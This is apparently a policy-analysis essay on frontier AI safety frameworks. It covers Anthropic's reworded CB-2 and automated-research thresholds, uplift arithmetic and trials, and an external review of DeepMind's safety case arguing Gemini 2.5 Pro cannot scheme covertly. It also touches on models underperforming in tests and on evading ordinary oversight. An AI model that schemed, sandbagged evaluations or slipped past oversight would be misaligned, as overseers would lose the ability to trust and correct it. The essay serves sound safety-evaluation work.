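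In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stricter set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed them, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on important tests, and the company could not rule the need out. Anthropic later said that the safeguards had proved feasible and that its policy had pushed it to develop them, so in this case a rule fixed in advance had its intended effect.

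The argument about competitors gives a company reasons not to promise that it will stop if a model proves dangerous, but the company can still commit in advance to which results would count as dangerous. A developer that accepts everything Anthropic says about competition could publish the cut-offs in its capability profile before testing and, if a model crossed them, explain at release why it went ahead.

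### The critics' reply

In his review of the August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz describes how flexible rules have changed what he expects of developers. He writes that he takes these policies seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find a way around it. If a model stays under the threshold but is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to capture, he expects the developer to act as if it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good release decisions.

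A policy read in this way shows outsiders what a company cares about, but they have to trust its judgement on the rest. That may be reasonable while the judgement is good, but rules matter most when a company under commercial pressure has persuaded itself that a worrying result does not count, and then such a policy offers no protection. Mowshowitz wants developers to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because he expects people rushing towards a release to rationalise.

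Mowshowitz argues that companies should be able to loosen their rules, because a company that could only make them stricter would never dare to write strict ones. Similarly, a company that expects criticism for every change will write a less ambitious policy to begin with. But he thinks the bar for loosening a rule should be much higher than it is now, especially when a decision is pending.

Even under flexible rules, outsiders can examine the developer's argument instead of relying on trust alone. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic's case that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research. METR saw some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. A fixed rule could not have replaced this serious criticism. But Anthropic had broken no rule by making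 a weak argument, so the finding did not require any action. Anthropic had foreseen part of this problem when it wrote in Version 3.0 that people may differ widely over what makes a good risk assessment.

### Two thresholds reworded in 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was the first to apply new wordings of two thresholds, for novel biological and chemical weapons (CB-2) and for automated AI research. The company had made the changes between April and July. The comparison of company policies above gives the current definitions, and the table shows what changed.

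| Threshold | Wording in February 2026 | Changes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-2 | Models that can "significantly help threat actors" make and use weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | 26 May: models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed; damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "To better track the threat model of concern" |
| AI research | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | 2 April: progress at twice the pace expected without AI's help, or models that could replace the research staff. 8 July: progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much | April: readers could have taken the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. July: AI that merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere should not count |

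It is unclear whether Anthropic's models would have crossed the CB-2 threshold as it was worded in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report concludes that the models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The February wording described significant help to such people, but it also required weapons far worse than COVID-19. The May wording made the threshold harder to reach in terms of the help given, but easier in terms of how severe the weapons must be. Whether the models would have crossed the old threshold therefore depends on how much they help with the very worst weapons, which the general finding of significant uplift does not establish.

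The new wording is also difficult to test. In an independent assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that Anthropic's CB-2 conclusion depended mostly on exercises in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. MCNAIR calculated that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, one unusually impressed or unimpressed expert could change the result. Anthropic could at least state beforehand how many experts it will ask and what ratings would worry it.

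A small change to the wording of the AI research threshold can determine whether it is met. Suppose AI progress never exceeded 10 points a year on some index before AI began to contribute, would now have slowed to 6 without AI's help, and is running at 12. This meets the April condition on pace, because 12 is twice 6, but not the July condition, under which progress would also have to reach 20. Anthropic's reason for the change is that such a trend might just continue, while the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration. That reasoning is coherent, but a company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would have made the same change. Under the policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can require an outside review of any risk report. Once a model has crossed this threshold, outside review of a heavily redacted report is compulsory even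 if the trust does not ask for it. In November the company announced that the threshold had nevertheless been met, which is evidence against the suspicion that the wording was designed to prevent that.

Anthropic dates every version of its policy, keeps the old ones online and publishes copies of some with the changes marked. Readers can therefore look up the earlier standard, apply it themselves and find changes that the company's log leaves out. The log's one-line explanation of the CB-2 revision does not mention the lower bar for damage. The July entry explains the added comparison with past progress but omits a second edit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required only a trend that "could lead to" even greater acceleration, but since July the policy has required one that "seems likely to" do so.

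A change log cannot show what the people who made a change already knew. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for weeks when the April wording took effect, and the company had published that model's biology results before it reworded CB-2. Those results may have had no influence on the new wordings, or they may have improved them by revealing that the old definitions were badly drafted. The dates fit both explanations, but they would also fit a company that had changed a threshold to avoid being constrained by it.

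Anthropic could reduce this doubt by noting in each entry which models' results its writers had seen, and by assessing current models under both the old and the new wording in the next risk report. METR (2026) took a similar step in May, when Anthropic planned changes to the report METR had reviewed. It published its original review beside the updated one and listed the differences. More strictly, Anthropic could apply a looser threshold only to models whose testing has not yet begun. If the old threshold was wrong, one model would then have unnecessary safeguards for a few months, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of showing that nobody chose the new wording to clear that model.

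## From what a model can do to how much it helps an attacker

A capability profile records what a model can do, but thresholds such as CB-2 concern how much the model would help someone. The same ability can help some people much more than others. A model that explains a laboratory technique adds little for a specialist who uses the technique every day, a beginner who could learn it from a free video, or anyone whose main difficulty is something else, such as getting equipment.

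For a given actor with given tools, let P₀ be the chance of success without the model and P₁ the chance with it. Uplift can be expressed as the difference, P₁ − P₀, or the ratio, P₁/P₀, which can give very different impressions. Going from 0.1 to 1 per cent is a tenfold rise but adds only 0.9 percentage points, while going from 40 to 60 per cent is only a 1.5-fold rise but adds 20 points.

Ratios can also stop making sense when the baseline is high. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, noticed this in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had set one danger threshold at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, which put the threshold at 125 per cent, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could go above 100. A developer that gives both probabilities avoids this confusion, because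 readers can calculate the difference and the ratio themselves.

Uplift also depends on the baseline, and developers use different ones. If another company already sells an equally capable model, a new release adds almost nothing to what attackers can do today. It may still add a lot compared with the tools of 2023, which Anthropic used as its baseline for Mythos Preview. A developer that compared each release only with today's alternatives could approve every one while the total help available to attackers kept growing.

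### An attack in four stages

Suppose a gang that wants to extort money from a company must complete four stages, and that success at one stage does not affect the chances at the next. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then the product of the chances of success at each stage.

| Stage | Without the model | Model helps with every stage except spreading | Model helps with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
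| Getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spreading through it unnoticed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Making the company pay | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Moving the money out of reach | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Whole attack | 2% | 7.7% | 15.4% |

Spreading unnoticed is the bottleneck. If the gang could do it every time, its overall chance of success would rise fivefold, more than if it perfected any other single stage. A model that does not help the gang spread unnoticed still makes the attack almost four times as likely to succeed, although the gang's chance could never exceed 20 per cent however much the model improved the other stages. An entry recording that a model cannot do the hardest step therefore supports a limit on uplift but does not rule uplift out.

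The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, which is rarely true, because people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the others. Suppose one gang in five is skilled and has chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 of completing the four stages, while the rest have chances of 0.4, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.3. The average chance at each stage is the same as in the table's first column, but gangs now succeed 10.6 per cent of the time on average, instead of 2 per cent. Skilled gangs succeed 52 per cent of the time and the others 0.24 per cent. Developers need to estimate uplift separately for each kind of attacker, because a single average hides these differences.

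A mistake in one step can also carry over to later steps. If a model writes a convincing plan with a hidden flaw, the gang finishes planning quickly but fails later for a reason it does not understand. Multiplying the chances of success at each step would count the model's help with the plan but not the later failure caused by the flaw.

The table also leaves out time. A model that improves none of the four chances but halves the time each attack takes would let the gang attack 20 companies instead of 10. At 2 per cent per attack, the gang's chance of at least one success would rise from 18 to 33 per cent.

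### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways for developers to judge risk from test results. A capability profile has to provide different information for each.

| Assessment | What the developer argues | What it needs from the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | The new model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or similar to one that particular safeguards made safe | Entries for both models on every ability the earlier judgement relied on, measured under the same conditions |
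| Bottleneck | The model cannot remove a step that stops attackers | An entry recording that the ability is absent, based on at least as much elicitation as the attacker could manage |
| Threat simulation | People with the model do not get much further through a realistic series of steps than people without it | Entries that help the developer choose which steps to simulate; the trial then measures uplift directly |

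Developers can use these methods in order of the resources they require. A relative assessment is usually enough for a model well behind the frontier. If that isn't enough, the developer looks for a remaining bottleneck and can run a simulation if it finds none. To check for a bottleneck, developers often compare a novice using the model with a human expert on a key task. If the novice still does much worse, they take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum points out that this assumes attackers below expert level pose no unacceptable risk.

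A bottleneck assessment can also fail because the experts picked the wrong bottleneck, or because attackers combine two models. If one model produces good ideas but cannot work out the details, and another can work out details but does not produce good ideas, each could fail the test alone while the pair would pass. A profile describes one model, so it cannot rule this out.

Relative assessments take little effort, but they can miss small increases that compound. Suppose a developer accepts any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a fifth compared with the previous model. Starting from 2 per cent, the chance could reach 5 per cent after five models and 12 per cent after ten, though no single release would look like a big change. The Forum notes that even small gains on tests can matter when a model is close to a threshold, and that many developers may set in advance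 how large a gain triggers fuller testing. Such a trigger catches gradual growth only if developers measure the gain from a fixed model rather than the latest one.

A relative assessment also inherits any mistake about the older model. For example, when Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the automated AI research threshold, it relied partly on Sonnet 5 doing worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Test scores can also be wrong. While preparing the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic discovered that faulty tool calls had affected some of its biology tests of Opus 4.8. The corrections were very minor, but Anthropic had already published its conclusions about Opus 4.8.

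A relative finding can also make such an error harder to catch. Anthropic may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment. This is usually reasonable, but if the comparison is wrong, there may be no trial to reveal it.

Arguments that compare a model with earlier ones are safer when they support caution. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help with known biological weapons partly because it generally outperforms earlier models for which the company could not rule this out. If the earlier judgements were too cautious, the result is unnecessary safeguards rather than a dangerous release.

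### What controlled trials have found

Controlled trials measure uplift by giving a model to some participants and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks, and Anthropic has run smaller trials with trained scientists. The table gives each model's age as of December 2026.

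| Trial | Participants and comparison | Main result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: laboratory work | 153 novices; 77 with AI and the internet, 76 with the internet only | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it completed the core tasks | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others from mid-2025; about 18 months old |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*: questions and programming in biology | Groups of 10 and 47 novices; AI compared with the internet only | About four times as accurate with AI | Available by February 2026; at least nine months old |
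| Anthropic: writing a virology protocol | 28 PhD-level biologists; 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only | Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 fatal errors and Opus 4.6 group 6.6; Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group | Mythos Preview; eight months old |
| Anthropic: planning exercise in chemistry | 10 PhD chemists; 7 with Mythos 5, 3 with the internet only | Moderate uplift | Mythos 5; six months old |

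The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the most informative about physical work. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks that represent part of the work of making a virus. Those in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

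Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. This does not show that AI was useless, because the trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group, which had no AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

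The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, they combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

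Hong and colleagues reasonably call this benefit modest, but it applies to a single task. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of four independent stages, the whole attack would become about four times as likely to succeed. The AI group did no better on the full sequence, so the trial provides no evidence that the gains compounded in this way, but too few people finished to rule it out.

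One reason to expect more from the AI group was that o3, one of the models they could use, had beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). In the laboratory, the models often gave novices wrong information about which materials to use, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

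On the computer-based tasks, novices with AI did far better than those without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone. Similarly, in Anthropic's protocol trial, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 fatal errors when it worked by itself with extra tools, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. People can get most of the benefit in a written task by passing on the model's answer, but in a laboratory they still have to carry it out.

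The protocol trial also shows that a model can clearly improve a protocol without making it good enough to succeed. Each of the errors Anthropic counted would have made the whole procedure fail, and even the best protocol contained two. The company had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable.

None of these trials included the strongest models now on sale, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case at the frontier. Their trial is evidence that test scores can greatly overstate how much a model helps with physical work, but it is weaker evidence that a model from late 2026 gives little help.

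New laboratory trials would still be imperfect. Ho and Berg point out that a trial can overestimate uplift because it provides a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or underestimate it because real attackers may have more time and determination than the participants. Hong's participants did not have to obtain materials or set anything up, and they had eight weeks.

### The CB-2 judgement from Mythos Preview onwards

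In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2 because the model was too weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting promising hypotheses from unpromising ones. Anthropic treated these weaknesses as bottlenecks and inferred that the model gave limited uplift to people who could not already develop the weapons CB-2 covers. It was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who could.

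Anthropic had several kinds of evidence for these weaknesses. Red-teamers found that the model elaborated on bad ideas instead of challenging them. Separately, ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours to produce a plan with the model's help, and expert graders found gaps in even the best plans. Anthropic had also decided to treat the red-team ratings as a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, compared the model's help to that of a world-leading expert, but none did.

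Anthropic reworded the threshold in May. Before that, it conceded that the old wording, read very literally, already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made the relevant people more productive.

| Model | Judgement on CB-2 | Main weaknesses cited |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not reached | Open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement, hypothesis triage |
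| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Not reached, but "near the border" | Open-ended ideas and design, strategic judgement |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Not reached, with some uncertainty | New ideas, strategic judgement, technical calibration (knowing how reliable its own answers are), mistakes that only experts would catch |

In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) said it was much less clear than for earlier models whether the model had crossed the threshold. It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success, and might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Anthropic did not place the model over the threshold, but it still restricted access to the model's biology abilities.

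The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an earlier round of the crop protection exercise, in which six teams worked with Mythos 5. Three teams had expertise in plant disease and three did not. Two of the non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge on at least some tasks.

That is a reasonable reading, but the exercise had only three teams on each side. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would still take the top two places one time in five. Specialists could also have a real advantage that such a small exercise failed to show. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. Neither round included teams working without a model, so the exercise compares people with different knowledge and does not measure uplift directly.

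Some of the weaknesses from April also appeared to be shrinking. Red-teamers listed ranking options against several criteria as one of Mythos 5's strengths. In a prediction task from gene therapy research, the model held up when testers gave it potentially misleading data, while earlier models did worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. By September, according to Anthropic, staff scientists who tried Mythos 5.1 reported that it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. But other testers found that it gave over-optimistic plans until someone challenged them.

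The expert ratings did not show steady progress. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5. Two chemists compared its help to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. With so few raters, a change in the panel could hide a real change in the model.

Graders estimated 15 working days for the later exercises with Mythos 5.2, compared with an average of 72.5 days for Mythos 5 in the crop exercise. The tasks were different, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean the newer model was less helpful. Mythos 5.2's low feasibility scores suggest that turning ideas into workable plans was still difficult, which fits Anthropic's decision to keep it below CB-2.

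### Which attackers the weaknesses would stop

A team without a leading specialist needs someone to come up with new ideas, choose among them and notice when a plan will fail. If the model is weak at these tasks, that supports the fairly narrow conclusion that it cannot fully replace the specialist. The reworded CB-2 threshold depends on whether a model can do so, and the evidence up to September supports Anthropic's answer, although with less confidence for each generation of Mythos models than the April card had suggested.

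The same weaknesses are a poor guide to how much the model would help a team that already has such a specialist. The specialist can provide the ideas and judgement, while the model reads the literature, works out details and saves weeks of work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so "below CB-2" cannot mean "no serious uplift" for them. The Frontier Model Forum gives nearly the same example of a badly chosen bottleneck, in which a model fails tests of whether it can come up with new ideas but may still help with a weapon in ways that nobody tested.

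A novice trying to copy a known weapon hardly needs new ideas, because the method already exists. The novice is more likely to fail at the practical work or act on a mistake that an expert would have caught. Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers this case.

A simple calculation shows why errors affect expert and novice attackers so differently. Suppose a plan contains seven fatal errors without a model's help and four with it. An expert notices and corrects each error 80 per cent of the time, and a novice 20 per cent.

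| Attacker | Corrects all seven errors | Corrects all four errors | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 21% | 41% | 20 points | 2 |
| Novice | 0.001% | 0.16% | 0.16 points | 125 |

The expert gains far more in percentage points, although the novice's ratio is much larger. But there are many more novices than experts. If a thousand novices tried with the model's help, we would expect one or two to correct all four errors, compared with almost none without it. They would still have to do the practical work, so this is not an estimate of successful attacks. Still, a tiny uplift per person can matter when many people have access.

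Some of the weaknesses may also disappear without a new model. Anthropic expects that better prompting and tools could reduce invented citations and the model's tendency to lose track of instructions in long sessions. It also found that getting the best scientific work out of Mythos 5 took expertise in the subject and in using AI. The need for both protects against an isolated novice, but less against a team that includes someone skilled at using AI. The company could not test the model's designs in a laboratory, so its experts may have judged them too harshly or too generously.

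The cards for April, June and September all mention "poor strategic judgement", but readers cannot tell from the phrase how much the model improved from one card to the next. Testers of Mythos 5 found that it often noticed flaws planted in a request but carried out the request anyway. A profile entry could make this weakness measurable by stating that the model advises against a plan with a planted fatal flaw in fewer than half of cases, and that a rate above 80 per cent on new plans would refute the claim. Testers could measure the rate on harmless research problems, and the next card could report whether the weakness remained.

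## Checking a developer's safety judgement against the profile

Developers judge the safety of their own models and usually want the release to go ahead. A capability profile lets others check that judgement by tracing it to specific statements about what the model cannot do. No developer publishes a complete profile yet, but reviewers can already follow the same steps by collecting those statements from system cards, risk reports and other documents.

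### A procedure for reviewers

Suppose the developer in the invented entry on four-week research projects wants to give all its staff access to build 3.4 of the model with ordinary monitoring. A reviewer could check that decision in five steps.

1. Find the safety claim, and note which model version, form of release and date it covers. Here the developer claims that build 3.4 is safe for use throughout the company because it cannot do AI research without human help.
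2. List the "cannot" statements that the claim depends on, including any that the developer left unstated. This claim assumes that the model cannot run a long project and cannot choose worthwhile experiments. The reviewer should also ask whether the harm could happen without those abilities.
3. Find the profile entry for each statement. The statement about long projects has an entry with 70 per cent confidence. The one about choosing experiments has no entry, so the claim depends partly on an inability that nobody has reported testing.
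4. Test the evidence. The testers did not fine-tune the model, but the company's own researchers could, so the tests may have understated what the model can do in their hands.
5. Look for contradictions with the developer's other documents and with what people have seen the model do. If the company's engineering blog describes a project that the model ran alone for five weeks, the entry may be wrong.

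User reports need careful interpretation because people publish their successes and rarely count their failures. According to the entry, fewer than one attempt in ten succeeds. If a thousand people try and 1 per cent succeed, ten success stories could appear online without contradicting it. A single success refutes an entry only if the stated success rate is zero.

At the end, the reviewer can mark each statement as supported, doubtful, contradicted or missing. If the profile has no entry for a statement, the developer should either supply one or stop relying on the statement, although a missing entry does not prove that the release is unsafe.

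### Safety cases that argue from inability

This procedure resembles the review of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that such cases typically use: the model lacks dangerous abilities, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, and the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A profile can support only the first argument. For the other two, it shows how much harm the safeguards or the model's good behaviour would have to prevent.

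In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

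An argument that needs only one of its "cannot" statements to be true is more likely to hold than one that needs them all to be true. If a reviewer is 80 per cent confident in each of two statements, and any errors are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 96 per cent (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), while the chance that both are true is only 64 per cent. But a single fault could make both statements wrong. Suppose that half of the reviewer's doubt about each statement comes from the possibility that the model is underperforming in all its tests. The chance that at least one statement is true then falls to about 89 per cent.

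### The outside review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, and each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

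The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety arguments that separates claims, arguments and evidence. They first read the case independently and noted their concerns. Then they checked its scope and logic, worked out several ways the model could cause harm, and looked for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a step in the argument. They also tried to build arguments for the opposite conclusion.

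The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, but they found that important terms were undefined. DeepMind did not specify what counted as "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. DeepMind also did not make clear whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The case covered "internal deployment", but the risks differ greatly depending on whether that means use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

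The reviewers also objected to DeepMind's inference that a model lacking these abilities is safe. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found little evidence for this beyond an analogy with human employees, and gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

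The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were accidents, but they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage. A scheming model might need to get only one such change through. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion mark, so the objection depends mostly on CrowdStrike, but one good counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that such harm is impossible under ordinary oversight. A profile could therefore be right about a model's stealth and awareness while the safety judgement based on it was wrong. This is why the second step of the procedure is to check whether the harm requires the missing ability.

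The case also didn't state when it would stop being valid. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so DeepMind is working to improve abilities that would undermine its own argument. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate the case. A profile entry does this in its refuting observation.

They studied DeepMind's safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but could not tell whether the company had used the case in its release decision or had written it as exploratory research. Because the case covered internal deployment, it could not have justified the public release on its own. DeepMind could have settled the question with one sentence in the model card naming the arguments its decision relied on.

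### Automated AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 statements about automated AI research are harder to check because they come from several documents with different dates and subjects. To judge that its two-part threshold has not been met, Anthropic has to hold both that its models cannot replace its research staff at a competitive cost and that AI has not doubled the pace of progress and is not expected to.

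Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, rated the risk from automated research as low. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic therefore relied more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work. The public report put the speedup at "less than a factor of 2".

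METR had already criticised this part of the February report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), objecting, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By August this had become the main question. METR also read the private version of the new report, and published its conclusions on 5 November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

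The private version expressed less certainty than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But in the private version, Anthropic also said that the overall effect could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

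#### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published the results of its own 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined internal benchmark scores, training data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

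The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The error range was 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that this covered only uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate could be from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

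These figures describe progress from all causes. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80 per cent of the increase over the old pace, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times that pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). To meet the threshold, AI need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, but progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so METR's comparison may overstate the recent acceleration relative to the policy's baseline.

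#### The system card and the filing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In the system card, the company concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The next day, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the documents and concluded that both statements could be true.

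The table sets out the question that each document answered.

| Document | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Had AI doubled the pace of research by mid-July? | Not yet |
| August risk report, private version | The same | Probably not, but plausibly |
| METR's review, 5 November | Had the models of mid-July crossed the threshold? | Plausibly, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards no |
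| METR's assessment, 5 November | How fast were Anthropic's models improving in October? | About twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | Does this model meet the threshold? | No, with some uncertainty |
| Securities filing, 10 November | Has the company met the threshold? | Yes, because of expected progress |

The clearest conflict is between the two versions of the August report. Both describe the same quantity over the same period, but the public version would have left a reader much more confident that AI had not doubled the pace. METR and Anthropic disagreed less about July than the headlines suggested. Most researchers on both sides leaned the same way, and the two sides differed mainly over how much doubt to show the public.

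The system card and the filing are consistent, because the system card covers a single model, while the filing is about progress across models, including ones that do not exist yet. Under the policy, the company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubling. This rule makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time it shows up in test scores, so a company that waited for the scores would always act late. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

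METR's October estimate does not contradict the August report either, since the periods they cover are three months apart. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own estimates also rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for Haiku. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

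Other published numbers measure something else, though they can look like contradictions. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimated from such figures that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though not all of his colleagues at METR agree with him. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work.

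A company can double its researchers' output without doubling its progress, because experiments also need computing power. Suppose that, with computing power fixed, progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' output. Doubling output would then speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.4, and output would have to quadruple for progress to double. The real relationship is unknown, but Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement that progress had not yet doubled.

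#### What a shared profile would have made clear

If the risk report, system card and filing had all cited the same dated entries, readers could have seen which facts changed from one document to the next. Nothing in the two November documents suggests that Anthropic's view of Mythos 5.2's research abilities changed overnight.

Anthropic could record the pace of progress beside the profile in the same format, although it is not one of a model's abilities. The table shows such an entry, based on METR's findings except for the refuting observation, which is an invented example.

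| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks faster than between March 2024 and October 2025 |
| Level | About twice as fast; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Test conditions | Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with unreleased models included |
| Evidence | Scores growing 1.9 times as fast as before; 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions; 1.4 with other companies' models included; about 15 interviews; further evidence withheld |
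| Confidence | Likely, in the view of most of the team |
| Refuting observation | Growth since October 2025 falls below 1.3 times the earlier rate once scores for the next four models are in |
| Date | October 2026 |

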